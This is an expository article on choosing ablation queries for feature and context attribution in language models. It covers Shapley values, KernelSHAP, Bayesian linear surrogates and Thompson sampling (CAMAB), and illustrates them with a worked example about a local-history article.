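# Bandit and Thompson-sampling methods for choosing ablation queries in feature attribution

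## Scoring input segments by ablation under a query budget

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input an attribution score, which measures that part's effect on the output. The most direct way to get these scores is ablation, which means removing some parts of the input, running the model again, and measuring how much the output changes. Researchers have done this with the columns of a loan application, patches of an image, neurons inside a network, and more recently the documents given to a language model along with a question. In *CONTEXTCITE*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) named this last task context attribution, which means finding the parts of a context that led the model to generate a particular statement.

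Ablation measures how much a sentence in the input caused the model's answer. It should give a score near zero to a sentence that merely agrees with what the model learned in training, and a high score to a sentence that the answer depends on, even if the answer gets its meaning wrong.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) breaks ablation-based attribution methods down into three choices: how to remove part of the input, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the measurements. Because each measurement requires a new run of the model, a method with a limited query budget must also choose which removals to test. Bandit methods aim to make that choice well.

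### A question, twenty sentences and an answer

Suppose someone gives a language model a 20-sentence local-history article and asks, "When did the Ellerby footbridge open, and who designed it?" The model answers that the bridge opened in 1932 and that Ada Marsh designed it. Sentences 4 and 13 both give the year, in the same words. Sentence 9 names the designer, and the other 17 sentences are about tolls and floods.

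Each sentence here is a segment, a part of the input that the user keeps or removes as a unit. An ablation query is one run of the model with a chosen subset S of the segments kept and the rest removed. The model does not write a new answer in such a run. The user supplies the original answer and reads off the probability that the model assigns to each of its tokens (words or pieces of words) in turn. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, average the logarithms of those probabilities, which gives the value function

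V(S) = (1/L) · Σₜ log P(rₜ | question, S, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁),

where r₁ to r_L are the L tokens of the original answer. V(S) would be zero if the model were certain of every token, and it falls as the answer becomes less likely. Say that V is −0.2 with the whole article in place, a typical probability of about 0.82 per token, and −2.2 with no article at all, about 0.11 per token. Between those two, let everything depend on the three useful sentences:

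| Kept among sentences 4, 9 and 13 | V(S) |
|---|---|
| none | −2.2 |
| 9 only | −1.6 |
| 4, 13 or both, without 9 | −0.8 |
| 9, together with 4, 13 or both | −0.2 |

The numbers are invented and much cleaner than real ones, in which every sentence changes V slightly. More importantly, no user would have this table, because twenty sentences have 2^20 = 1,048,576 subsets. Pan and colleagues timed 100 queries to a hosted model with 8 billion parameters at about 34 seconds. At that rate, the complete table for one answer to one question would take about four days, and each further sentence would double the time. The query budgets T in their experiments were 20, 40, 60 and 100. Even 100 queries cover fewer than one in 10,000 of the footbridge article's subsets.

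### Leave-one-out and Shapley scores

The cheapest sensible score comes from removing each sentence once. The leave-one-out score of sentence i is the fall in V when sentence i alone goes missing from the full context. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, call this perhaps the simplest and most interpretable notion of importance, and they count its cost at one run per segment plus one for the full context. That makes 21 runs for the footbridge article, just over the smallest of the budgets above. (Much of their paper is about making those runs cheaper, for instance by scoring whole paragraphs first or by using a smaller model from the same family as a stand-in.)

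Sentence 9 gets a leave-one-out score of −0.2 − (−0.8) = 0.6. Sentences 4 and 13 each get zero, because when either is removed, the other still supplies the year. Leave-one-out therefore gives no sentence credit for the year, even though the year accounts for most of the article's effect on the answer.

The Shapley value avoids this by looking at smaller subsets too. It comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to split a jointly earned profit. Call V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) the marginal contribution of segment i to the subset S. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these contributions over all subsets that lack i. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, write it as

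φᵢ = Σ over S without i of [1 / (n · C(n−1, |S|))] · [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)],

where n is the number of segments, |S| is the size of S, and C(n−1, |S|) counts the subsets of that size. The weights look fussy, but they do something simple: each subset size gets the same total weight, 1/n, and the subsets of one size share it equally. An equivalent recipe is to add the sentences to an empty context in random order, note how much V rises when sentence i goes in, and average over all orders.

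In half of all orders, sentence 4 comes before sentence 13, and adding it raises V by 1.4. In the other half, sentence 13 has already supplied the year, so adding sentence 4 does not change V. The Shapley value of sentence 4 is the average, 0.7, and sentence 13 has the same value. Sentence 9 always adds 0.6, so its value is 0.6. The three scores sum to 2.0, which is the full change in V from −2.2 to −0.2, as Shapley values always do.

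The two rules therefore produce different rankings as well as different scores. Sentence 9 is the only sentence that matters under leave-one-out, but it ranks third by Shapley value.

Whether Shapley values or leave-one-out scores are more suitable depends on the aim. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) considers two identical players, where either alone earns 1 and both together still earn 1. Each gets a Shapley value of 1/2, which the paper counts as a failing because a player that adds nothing to its twin still gets credit. That complaint is fair if the aim is to detect redundancy. For a user who wants to know where "1932" came from, the serious error is that leave-one-out gives duplicate sources a score of zero.

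Duplicates are common enough in real documents for this to matter. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, searched long PDF reports for facts that benchmark questions depend on, and found a copy outside the officially marked location for about one question in five. They then gave four models six-page inputs that contained a copy. Of the answers each model got right, 41 to 56% stayed correct when the researchers masked the marked region but failed when they masked every copy. The samples are small, 25 to 32 answers per model, and the inputs contained copies by design, so the percentages do not describe documents in general. They do show that masking one region can understate how much an answer depends on a fact. Yuan and colleagues therefore distinguish whether a region is necessary from whether the answer depends on the fact stated there. They add that no masking test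 can determine which copy the model read.

They also fitted scores to 128 random ablations of the same inputs. The marked passage received about a third of the score of a comparable passage without copies, while all the copies together received about as much as that comparable passage. This is the Shapley-like pattern from the example, and its drawback is that each copy's score shrinks as the number of copies grows. If seven sentences gave the year of the footbridge, each would have a Shapley value of 0.2, and a reader skimming the scores might dismiss them all.

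### Linear surrogates and KernelSHAP

An exact Shapley value needs V for every subset. The usual way round this is to fit a simple model to the subsets that the budget allows. A linear surrogate approximates V(S) by a baseline plus one weight for each segment kept:

g(S) = w₀ + Σ over i in S of wᵢ.

The weights then serve as attribution scores. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted such a surrogate to a context of 98 sentences with 32 random ablations, where leave-one-out would have taken 99 runs. This was enough because a given statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences, and their regression favours setting most weights to zero.

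A linear surrogate cannot represent duplicates, because a second copy adds nothing once the first is present, but a sum of fixed weights always counts both. Ordinary least squares on all the subsets of the footbridge article gives sentences 4 and 13 a weight of 0.7 each, sentence 9 a weight of 0.6 and the baseline a value of −1.85. The resulting surrogate misses the true V by 0.35 on every subset, even though its weights look sensible. For the full article it predicts +0.15, which is impossible because an average log-probability cannot be positive.

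KernelSHAP makes the surrogate's weights equal the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that this happens if the regression runs over all subsets and gives each one the weight

μ(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)].

For n = 20, a subset with one sentence has weight 0.05 and a subset with ten has a weight of about one millionth, so very small and very large subsets dominate the fit. The formula divides by zero for the empty and full subsets, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that KernelSHAP turns the resulting infinite weights into hard constraints. The baseline must equal V of the empty context, and the baseline plus all the surrogate's weights must equal V of the full context. In the example, the baseline becomes −2.2 and the three weights stay at 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The surrogate is now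 exact for the empty and full contexts but less accurate in between. It predicts −1.5 for the article with sentence 4 alone, while the true value is −0.8.

Summing over every subset takes too many model runs to be practical. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) describes a procedure that runs the model on the empty and full contexts, draws the remaining subsets at random with probabilities proportional to μ, runs the model on each, and solves the least-squares problem under the two constraints. With 20 sentences, about 30% of the draws keep either one sentence or nineteen. Covert and Lee found that the error of the result comes almost entirely from random sampling, with negligible bias, and that drawing each subset together with its complement reduces this error.

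One constraint ties the 20 weights together, which leaves 19 free. The constraints take two runs, so a budget of 40 leaves 38 to determine the weights. A budget of 20 leaves 18, which is too few to determine 19 weights without a further assumption about their likely values.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues sample every subset with equal probability, while KernelSHAP samples some subsets with higher probability than others. Both fix these probabilities before the first query and don't change them in response to the model's outputs. For a comparison with bandits, both therefore count as uniform sampling in a broad sense.

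### Three goals

How much a wasted query matters depends on what the scores are for. Some users want all the scores to be as accurate as possible. The natural measure is then the average squared error over all segments, so a query that reduces the error in the score of an irrelevant sentence about tolls counts as much as one that does the same for sentence 9.

Other users only want to know which k segments score highest. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of consumer credit in the United States, where a lender who rejects an application must tell the applicant the main reasons. The lender needs the right reasons but has little use for precise scores. In one credit decision from the paper, a feature scores so far above the rest that it is clearly in the top four early on. Its estimate is also noisy, so a procedure that requires equal precision for every feature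 keeps using runs on it. Kolpaczki and colleagues compared algorithms on both tasks and found that doing well at estimating all the scores does not reliably mean doing well at finding the top k, or vice versa.

A user may also want a small set of segments that preserves the answer, for example to show a reader the evidence or to shorten a prompt. *Explaining by Removing* calls this feature selection rather than attribution, because the result is a subset and not a list of numbers. It also differs from top-k identification, because the segments with the highest individual scores may not form the best subset. In the footbridge example, sentences 4 and 13 have the highest Shapley values, but keeping only those two gives a V of −0.8 because the designer's name is gone. Keeping 4 and 9 gives −0.2, as good as the whole article.

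### Arms, pulls and regret

Bandit theory studies how to use a limited number of trials well. Its name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) retells the standard story, in which a gambler faces several machines, or arms, whose average pay-outs are unknown. Each pull of an arm returns a random pay-out. The gambler can exploit the arm that has paid best so far or explore another that might pay better.

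Researchers have framed ablation as a bandit problem in two ways. Pan et al. treat each sentence as an arm and pull a set S of arms at once, with V(S) as the reward. Kolpaczki et al. and Kariyappa et al. also treat each feature as an arm, but pulling arm i means drawing a random subset and measuring the marginal contribution of i to it, which requires two values of V. If the subsets are drawn with the probabilities in the Shapley formula, the expected reward of arm i is its Shapley value, so the top k features are the k arms with the highest expected rewards.

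How much a player learns from pulling several arms at once depends on the feedback. Russo and colleagues give the example of a commuter who tries different routes to work. If she notes the time on every road along the way, she has semi-bandit feedback, which is a separate number for each element she chose. If she notes only the total time, she has full-bandit feedback, which is one number for the whole route. An ablation query gives full-bandit feedback, so a user who keeps ten sentences learns one V and can't tell from it which of the ten were responsible.

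Rejwan and Mansour (2019) explain in *Top-k Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* why this case is harder. Treating every subset as a separate arm is impractical, since there are 184,756 ways to keep exactly ten sentences out of twenty, and it ignores the information that overlapping subsets provide about each other. Their method recovers the value of each individual arm from the totals of carefully chosen overlapping sets. It assumes that each total is the sum of its parts, as the linear surrogate does, and duplicates violate this assumption.

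Bandit theory measures a player's performance by regret. Let μ* be the average pay-out of the best arm. Cumulative regret is the sum, over all T rounds, of the difference between μ* and the average pay-out of the arm pulled. Simple regret is the difference between μ* and the average pay-out of the arm the player recommends at the end. Suppose two arms pay out 60% and 50% of the time. A player who pulls each arm 20 times and then recommends the better one has a cumulative regret of 20 × 0.1 = 2 wins and a simple regret of zero.

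*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference between cumulative and simple regret with two kinds of trial. In a trial on patients with a severe disease, every wrong treatment harms someone, so cumulative regret matters. A company that tests skin cream formulas before selling any cares only about the formula it finally picks, so simple regret matters. Attribution is much more like the skin cream trial, because a query that destroys the answer uses as much of the budget as one that preserves it, and is often more informative. The paper also proves that the two aims conflict, since a smaller upper bound on a strategy's cumulative regret implies a larger lower bound on its simple regret. This is a reason to be slightly wary of Thompson sampling here, because the standard case for it rests on cumulative reward.

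### One round of Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for dividing patients between two treatments in a clinical trial. The idea is to keep a probability distribution over what is unknown, draw one possibility from it at random, and take the action that would be best if that possibility were true.

Suppose a player has won 6 times in 10 pulls on slot machine A and once in 2 pulls on machine B. A Beta distribution, with parameters a and b and mean a/(a + b), describes what the player knows about each machine's chance of paying. The player starts with Beta(1, 1) for each machine, which makes every chance between 0 and 1 equally likely, then adds 1 to a for each win and 1 to b for each loss. The resulting distribution, called the posterior, is Beta(7, 5) for machine A, with a mean of 0.58, and Beta(2, 2) for machine B, with a mean of 0.50 and a much wider spread.

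A greedy player compares the means and pulls A. A player who uses Thompson sampling draws one number from each posterior and pulls the arm with the higher draw. Suppose the draws are 0.55 for A and 0.71 for B, so the player pulls B and gets a reward. The posterior for B becomes Beta(3, 2), its mean rises to 0.60, and the posterior for A stays the same.

Under the initial posteriors, the draw for B beats the draw for A 38% of the time, which is also the probability, on the evidence so far, that B is the better machine. After B's win, this probability rises to 54%. If B had not paid out, it would have fallen to 23%. Thompson sampling therefore explores an arm less as evidence against it builds up. Russo and colleagues give a clearer example with three machines. Two have had a thousand pulls each, with success rates of about 0.6 and 0.4, and the third has had only a few. Thompson sampling picks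 them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. A player who explores by choosing at random would try the second machine as often as the third, even though the second is almost certainly worse than the first and the third is still uncertain.

Scoring sentences differs from playing slot machines in two ways. A machine's payout varies from pull to pull, but V(S) is the same every time apart from any numerical noise, so repeating a query is wasteful. Pulling one machine also gives no information about another, while a query that keeps sentences 4 and 9 is informative about every other subset that contains either of them. Pan and colleagues therefore replace the separate Beta distributions with one joint distribution over the weights of a linear surrogate, in a method they call CAMAB.

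### Choosing the next subset from earlier answers

Earlier answers could help the user choose the next query. Running the full footbridge article gives V = −0.2. Keeping only sentences 1 to 10 also gives −0.2, so sentences 11 to 20 can be dropped. Sentences 1 to 5 give −0.8, so something in 6 to 10 is worth 0.6. Sentences 1 to 8 still give −0.8, which leaves 9 or 10, and adding 9 to sentences 1 to 5 brings V back to −0.2. Sentences 1, 2, 3 and 9 give −1.6, so the year must be in 4 or 5. Sentences 4 and 9 alone give −0.2, so six queries after the first run, the user has found two sentences that preserve the answer as well as all twenty did.

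None of the same six queries keeps sentence 13. That doesn't matter to a user who wants a small sufficient subset, but a user who wants Shapley values has missed a sentence that ties for the highest score in the article, because the earlier results led every later query to leave it out. Random subsets are less efficient, but half of them contain sentence 13, and a quarter contain it without sentence 4.

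The two questions about bandit methods for attribution are whether the results so far can be used to choose the next subset to query, and whether subsets chosen this way work better than the same number drawn at random.

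## A Bayesian linear model of segment effects

The user who found sentences 4 and 9 in six queries had to remember what each result had ruled out. An algorithm must record this information explicitly, as an estimate of each segment's effect and the uncertainty of each estimate. Bayesian linear regression provides both. It also works with fewer queries than weights, because it starts from an assumption about which weights are likely.

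### The model and its update

Pan and colleagues write the value of a subset as

V(S) = w · x + ε.

Here x is a list that describes the query. Its first entry is always 1, and each later entry is 1 if the query keeps the corresponding segment and 0 if it does not. The list w holds the baseline and one weight per segment, so w · x is the linear surrogate from the previous section. The last term, ε, is random noise with mean zero and variance σ².

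Before the first query, each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance σₚ². Pan and colleagues set σₚ² to 1 and σ² to 0.01. They therefore assume that a weight lies between −2 and 2 with 95% probability, and that V(S) falls within about 0.2 of the surrogate's value 95% of the time.

After every query, the posterior is again a normal distribution over all the weights jointly. The algorithm stores it as a precision matrix B and a list f. At the start, B is the identity matrix divided by σₚ², and f is all zeros. When query x returns the value v, the update is

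B ← B + x xᵀ / σ²

f ← f + v x / σ².

The posterior mean is then B⁻¹f, and the posterior covariance matrix is B⁻¹. The matrix x xᵀ has a 1 wherever the query kept both the row's segment and the column's segment. With σ² = 0.01, each query therefore adds 100 to the diagonal entry of B for each segment it kept and to the entries for each pair it kept together.

Ridge regression gives the same estimates. It minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, which is σ²/σₚ² times the sum of the squared weights. Here σ²/σₚ² is only 0.01, but even a small penalty gives a single solution when infinitely many would fit the query results equally well.

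### Two queries on three segments

In an example with three segments, the user has already run the model on the empty context and subtracted the baseline from every result. (Without this step, early scores can include part of the baseline. If the first query keeps ten irrelevant sentences and returns −2.2, the baseline and the ten sentences all get a mean weight of −0.20, because that one result can't separate their effects.) The first query keeps segments 1 and 2 and returns 1.5. The second keeps segment 1 alone and returns 1.4.

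| | Segment 1: mean (variance) | Segment 2: mean (variance) | Segment 3: mean (variance) | Correlation of weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any query | 0 (1) | 0 (1) | 0 (1) | 0 |
| After {1, 2} returns 1.5 | 0.75 (0.50) | 0.75 (0.50) | 0 (1) | −0.99 |
| After {1} returns 1.4 | 1.39 (0.010) | 0.11 (0.020) | 0 (1) | −0.70 |

For segments 1 and 2, the precision matrix after the first query has 101 on the diagonal and 100 off it. Its inverse has 101/201 = 0.50 on the diagonal and −100/201 = −0.50 off it, which gives the correlation of −0.99. The first query reduced the variance of the sum of the two weights from 2 to 0.01. The variance of their difference stayed at 2, so the query gave no information about how to split the 1.5. The equal split comes entirely from the prior, which is the same for both segments and makes two moderate weights more likely than one large one. The lasso,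 the regression that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use, does not favor an equal split, because its penalty, the sum of the absolute weights, is the same for every split into two positive parts.

The second query measured segment 1 directly. The sum of segments 1 and 2 was already nearly certain, so subtracting segment 1 from it gave the weight of segment 2. That weight has twice the variance of segment 1's because it carries the error of both measurements. Segment 3 remains at its prior because neither query kept it. Its score of 0 looks like that of a harmless sentence about tolls, and only its variance of 1 shows that no query has tested it.

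### Noise in a repeatable measurement

The noise term can account for small differences in V when the same query is run twice. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four language models repeatedly on identical prompts and compared the probabilities of individual tokens. The probabilities varied because rounding errors depend on the order of the arithmetic, which depends on what else the processor is running. The variation was significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. Probabilities from hosted models also vary. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, and the log-probability of a given token kept fluctuating around its average.

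Better arithmetic would remove these fluctuations, but most of ε would probably remain, because it mainly represents the linear model's misfit. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) defines ε as the mismatch between the explanation and the behaviour of the model being explained near the input.

The misfit is sometimes small. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model answers a question about the weather in Antarctica, and two sentences account for most of the effect. Removing both changes the result by close to the sum of the two separate changes, so a linear surrogate fits well. (They measure the result in log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1 and a sum of weights does not.)

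The linear model fits the footbridge article poorly. Suppose the user first keeps sentences 4 and 13, which both give the year, and then keeps sentence 4 alone, and both queries return 1.4 above the baseline. With a noise variance of 0.01, the effect of sentence 13 has a posterior mean of 0.01 and a 95% interval from −0.26 to 0.29. This is badly overconfident, because the sentence's Shapley value is 0.7 and keeping it alone would also return 1.4. The best linear surrogate for this article misses every subset by 0.35, which corresponds to a noise variance of about 0.12. With that variance, the same two results give a mean of 0.12 and an interval from −0.72 to 0.97. The mean is still far too low, but the interval now contains 0.7 and is wide enough to show that two queries are too few to estimate the effect well.

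Statisticians who model computer simulations have met the same problem. *Cases for the nugget in modeling computer experiments* (Gramacy and Lee, 2010) argues for a noise term even when the simulation is deterministic. In each of 100 trials, Gramacy and Lee fitted flexible curves to ten random points of a known function and checked how much of the function lay inside the 90% intervals. Without a noise term, the curve had to pass through every point, and in the worst trial the intervals covered 6.5% of the function. With an estimated noise term, average coverage was close to 90%. The difference was much smaller for their functions of two and five variables, where adding the term raised average coverage from 87% to 90% and from 88% to 92%, respectively.

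Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues ran a test closer to attribution, because their model was linear and wrong, in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022). They fitted a straight line to data from a quadratic curve and set σ² to the true measurement noise, with no allowance for the misfit. Data points chosen to be informative then gave worse predictions than random ones. When the researchers assumed ten times as much noise, chosen and random points did about equally well. The improvement was nearly the same when they kept the originally chosen points, so it came almost entirely from less confident predictions. Their measure penalises confident errors heavily, which favours a larger σ² even though the line still doesn't fit the curve.

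Misfit also differs from real noise because repeating a run does not average it out. If the user runs {1, 2} a second time and gets 1.5 again, the update halves the variance of the sum, even though the second run was certain to give the same result. This happens because the formula treats each ε as a fresh random draw, which is reasonable when the subsets are random but much less so when an algorithm keeps returning to similar subsets.

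### Credible intervals in BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

A user rarely knows the size of the misfit in advance, so Slack and colleagues estimate it from the same queries as the weights. They start from KernelSHAP and LIME, which both fit linear surrogates to random perturbations of an input. LIME, introduced in 2016, gives more weight to perturbations close to the original input. The Bayesian versions, BayesSHAP and BayesLIME, keep each method's weighting of perturbations and add a credible interval to each score, a range that contains the segment's weight with a stated probability under the model.

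In both versions, a perturbation with proximity weight π has noise variance σ²/π, and each attribution score has prior variance σ². The unknown σ² has a prior of its own, a scaled inverse-chi-squared distribution. This prior acts like n₀ imaginary earlier observations with an average squared error of σ₀². After N perturbations, the estimate of σ² becomes

(n₀σ₀² + N s²) / (n₀ + N),

where s² is the weighted sum of squared errors plus the sum of the squared scores, all divided by N. Slack and colleagues set n₀ and σ₀² to one millionth, so that the data decide. Allowing for the uncertainty in σ² turns the normal distribution of each score into a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails when N is small.

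The prior variance of the scores is proportional to σ², so the ridge penalty is always 1, a hundred times the penalty under Pan and colleagues' settings. If every proximity weight is 1, the two results from the three-segment example give scores of 0.86 and 0.32 instead of 1.39 and 0.11. This stronger shrinkage towards zero has little effect after several hundred perturbations but can matter at a budget of 20.

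Slack and colleagues tested the 95% intervals by computing them from 100 perturbations and counting how often they contained the scores from 10,000 perturbations. The 13 test sets covered criminal records, loan applications, photographs and handwritten digits. BayesLIME's intervals contained the reference score 91.4 to 97.2% of the time, close to the nominal 95%. BayesSHAP's contained it 87.9 to 98.4% of the time and were somewhat overconfident on several sets, including both tabular ones.

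On images of the digit 4, a bad guess about the noise distorted BayesLIME's coverage when the prior was strong. A prior worth 100 observations with a σ₀² of 0.00001 cut coverage to 72.2%. An equally strong prior with a σ₀² of 1 or more raised it to 100%, which means the intervals were needlessly wide. With a weak prior, the choice of σ₀² made little difference.

These tests compare one linear fit with another that uses more perturbations, so they measure the error from using few perturbations but cannot detect nonlinearity. Slack and colleagues prove that, as the number of perturbations grows, the uncertainty in the scores goes to zero while the variance of ε approaches the squared misfit. In the footbridge article, the interval for sentence 4 would narrow around 0.7, but the surrogate would still be off by 0.35 on every subset. A narrow interval means that more random ablations would hardly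 change the score, whether or not the score describes the model well.

The evidence on stability is weaker. Slack and colleagues measured how much an explanation changes between an input and its close neighbours, and found the Bayesian versions 53% more stable on average than LIME and KernelSHAP. One of the eight comparisons, BayesSHAP on the loan data, showed no significant difference. But the Bayesian methods used focused sampling, which favours perturbations with uncertain predictions, while the originals sampled at random. Given the same perturbations, the posterior means equal the ordinary scores, so the Bayesian formula alone can't explain the gain, which must come from the choice of perturbations or some other difference in set-up.

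In a later comparison, Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) found little gain from BayesLIME over LIME. For *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, they explained each input several times with 500 queries and measured how far the top five features agreed between runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. BayesLIME scored lower than LIME on the criminal records (0.770 against 0.772) and the loan applications (0.631 against 0.645), and slightly higher on the digit images (0.765 against 0.733) and the photographs (0.755 against 0.704). These scores measure agreement between repeated runs rather than between neighbouring inputs, so they don't contradict the earlier result, but together the two results give little reason to expect steadier scores from BayesLIME.

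### How many more queries an interval needs

An estimate of the misfit also lets the user predict the cost of a more precise explanation. Slack and colleagues call the number of further queries "perturbations-to-go", and give it as

G = 4s² / [π̄ · (W/z)²] − S,

where S is the number of queries so far, π̄ is their average proximity weight, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. They describe W as the width of the interval, but in the formula it is the distance from the centre to either end.

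The factor of 4 comes from randomly including each segment in a query with probability one half. The segment's weight is then roughly the difference between two averages, one over the N/2 queries that include it and one over the N/2 that do not. Each average has variance 2s²/N, so the difference has variance 4s²/N. Setting this equal to (W/z)² and solving for N gives the formula, where π̄ corrects for queries that count less.

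Suppose the user has run 40 random ablations of the footbridge article, all with proximity weight 1, and has estimated s² as 0.35² = 0.1225. To know each weight to within 0.1, the user needs 0.49 / (0.1/1.96)² = 188 queries, or 148 more. A margin of 0.05 requires four times as many, or 753. With 100 queries, the largest number at which Pan and colleagues compared their method with another, the margin is about 0.14. Sentences 4 and 9 have weights of 0.7 and 0.6, so 100 random ablations can't reliably rank them.

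With a noise variance of 0.01, the same formula would give a margin of 0.1 after only 15 queries. The approximation does not hold with fewer queries than weights, so a user who relied on this result would stop far too early.

Slack and colleagues tested the formula on images of the digit 4, starting with 200 perturbations. They asked for six levels of precision and got intervals close to the requested widths. The estimated number of further perturbations varied a great deal between images, from 200 to 5,000 at the lowest precision and up to 20,000 at higher ones. Someone who can run a language model only 20 to 100 times cannot get intervals that narrow, so for them the formula is mainly useful for showing how imprecise the scores will be.

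### Why the covariance does not depend on the results

Adding up the updates to the precision matrix gives the posterior covariance after T queries:

Σ_T = [I/σₚ² + (1/σ²) · (x₁x₁ᵀ + … + x_T x_Tᵀ)]⁻¹.

The posterior covariance formula contains the prior variance, the noise variance and the subsets. The values v₁ to v_T enter only through f, which affects the mean. So if the noise variance is fixed in advance, the posterior covariance depends on which subsets the user queried but not on the resulting values.

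In the three-segment example, if the second query had returned 0.1 instead of 1.4, the means would have been 0.11 and 1.37, almost exactly swapped, but the variances would still have been 0.010 and 0.020, and the correlation −0.70. The user can therefore calculate exactly how much uncertainty a query will leave before running it. The user can't know the new mean in advance, but *Risk-Aware Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (a 2026 paper) shows that, averaged over the model's predicted results, it equals the current mean.

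Sloman and colleagues point out that all this holds even if the linear model is wrong. Suppose the user queries {1}, {2} and {1, 2}. The results might be 1.4, 1.4 and 1.4 if the two segments are duplicates, or 0.7, 0.7 and 1.4 if their effects add. The posterior means are 0.93 each in the first case and 0.70 each in the second, but the covariance matrix is the same in both, with a correlation of −0.50. The duplication shows up only in the errors of the fit, where the surrogate predicts 1.86 for the two duplicates together and the true value is 1.4.

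This undermines Pan and colleagues' claim that the precision matrix implicitly captures interactions between segments. Their evidence comes from a question about whether Dictyosperma and Huernia are both described as a genus. After 200 queries on 11 segments, the weights of two sentences about Huernia had a posterior correlation of +0.18, which they interpret as a sign that one sentence can substitute for the other. But a positive correlation here only means that, after accounting for the other segments, the queries kept the two together less often than independent choices would have. Earlier results may have contributed to this, because they helped determine the later subsets. The correlation could also be due to chance. Eleven segments form 55 pairs, and with 200 independent random subsets, at least one pair would show a correlation this large about half the time.

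The same fact limits any rule that chooses queries by posterior variance alone. Jarl, Scragg and Bånkestad (2026), in *Correcting Boundary Bias and Observation Independence in Bayesian Experimental Design*, call such rules open-loop. If the noise and prior settings stay fixed and the rule breaks ties consistently, the user can compute the whole list of queries before the first run, because the results don't affect it. Such a list may still be better than random subsets, but it is not adaptive.

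Estimating the noise variance does little to change this. In BayesLIME, a poor fit raises s² and widens every interval, but it multiplies the whole covariance matrix by one factor, so the correlations and the ranking of candidate queries by uncertainty stay the same. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) notes that earlier results become useful for planning when the experimenter must also infer the parameters of the prior covariance, since new estimates of these can change where the uncertainty lies. Jarl and colleagues refitted such parameters after every observation and found that it changed little.

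With fixed settings, results can influence the next query only through the posterior mean. In the three-segment example, a rule that uses the mean would favour keeping segment 1 after a result of 1.4 and segment 2 after a result of 0.1, while a rule based on variance alone would make the same choice in both cases.

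## Choosing subsets by Thompson sampling

Pan and colleagues built their method, CAMAB, on this Bayesian linear model. In each round, CAMAB uses the posterior mean and covariance to draw one set of weights, then queries the subset that would have the highest V if those weights were true. Pan and colleagues present it as a new application of an existing bandit algorithm.

### The CAMAB algorithm

The user supplies the segments, the question, the original answer and a budget of T queries. CAMAB then works as follows.

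1. Set up the precision matrix B and the list f from the prior.
2. Draw a weight for the baseline and for every segment, all jointly, from the normal distribution with mean B⁻¹f and covariance B⁻¹.
3. Keep every segment whose drawn weight is above zero and remove the rest. Record the choice as the list x.
4. Run the language model on the kept segments and read off V(S).
5. Update B and f with x and V(S), and compute the new posterior mean.
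6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until T queries have been made, then return the posterior means of the segment weights as attribution scores.

Pan and colleagues give the baseline the same prior as the segments, with mean 0 and variance 1, and keep the noise variance at 0.01. The baseline weight drawn doesn't affect step 3 because every query includes the baseline.

Step 3 finds the exact best subset for the drawn weights. Under the linear model, V is largest when the subset includes all the segments with positive weights and none with negative ones, so the algorithm doesn't have to search through all the possible subsets.

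The underlying method comes from Agrawal and Goyal (2014), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*. Their version also draws weights from a normal distribution and takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but its draws are much more spread out. To prove their regret bound, they scale the standard deviations by

v = R √(9 d ln(T/δ)),

where R is the scale of the noise, d is the number of weights and δ is the probability with which the bound may fail. With 21 weights, 40 rounds and a δ of 0.05, v is about 36R. CAMAB uses the noise standard deviation alone, so for well-measured weights its draws are about 36 times narrower. The wider draws would often give a clearly useful segment a negative weight, and the subsets would be much closer to random.

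The time needed to invert B grows with the cube of the number of segments, but the inversion still takes little computation. For 20 sentences, it takes roughly 10,000 arithmetic operations per round. Even if each of 2,000 tokens were a separate segment, it would take about as much arithmetic as a model with 8 billion parameters uses to process one token. In a timing test with 100 queries per explanation, Pan and colleagues found CAMAB about 8% faster than KernelSHAP, because its queries were shorter, averaging 2,085 tokens compared with 2,258.

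### Which segments the rule tests

After the two queries in the three-segment example, the weight of segment 1 had a mean of 1.39 and a standard deviation of 0.10. For segment 2 these were 0.11 and 0.14, and for segment 3, which neither query kept, they were 0 and 1. CAMAB draws a weight for each segment from its distribution and keeps the segment in the next query if the draw is positive. The chance of this is almost 1 for segment 1, because its mean is 14 standard deviations above zero. It is about 0.79 for segment 2 and exactly 0.5 for segment 3. The next subset is therefore {1, 2} or {1, 2, 3} with a probability of 39% each, and {1} or {1, 3} with a probability of 11% each.

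The user has already run {1, 2} and {1}, so half the time the next query repeats an old one and adds almost no information. The algorithm doesn't check for repeats. With 20 sentences, though, exact repeats are unlikely as long as the signs of many weights are uncertain.

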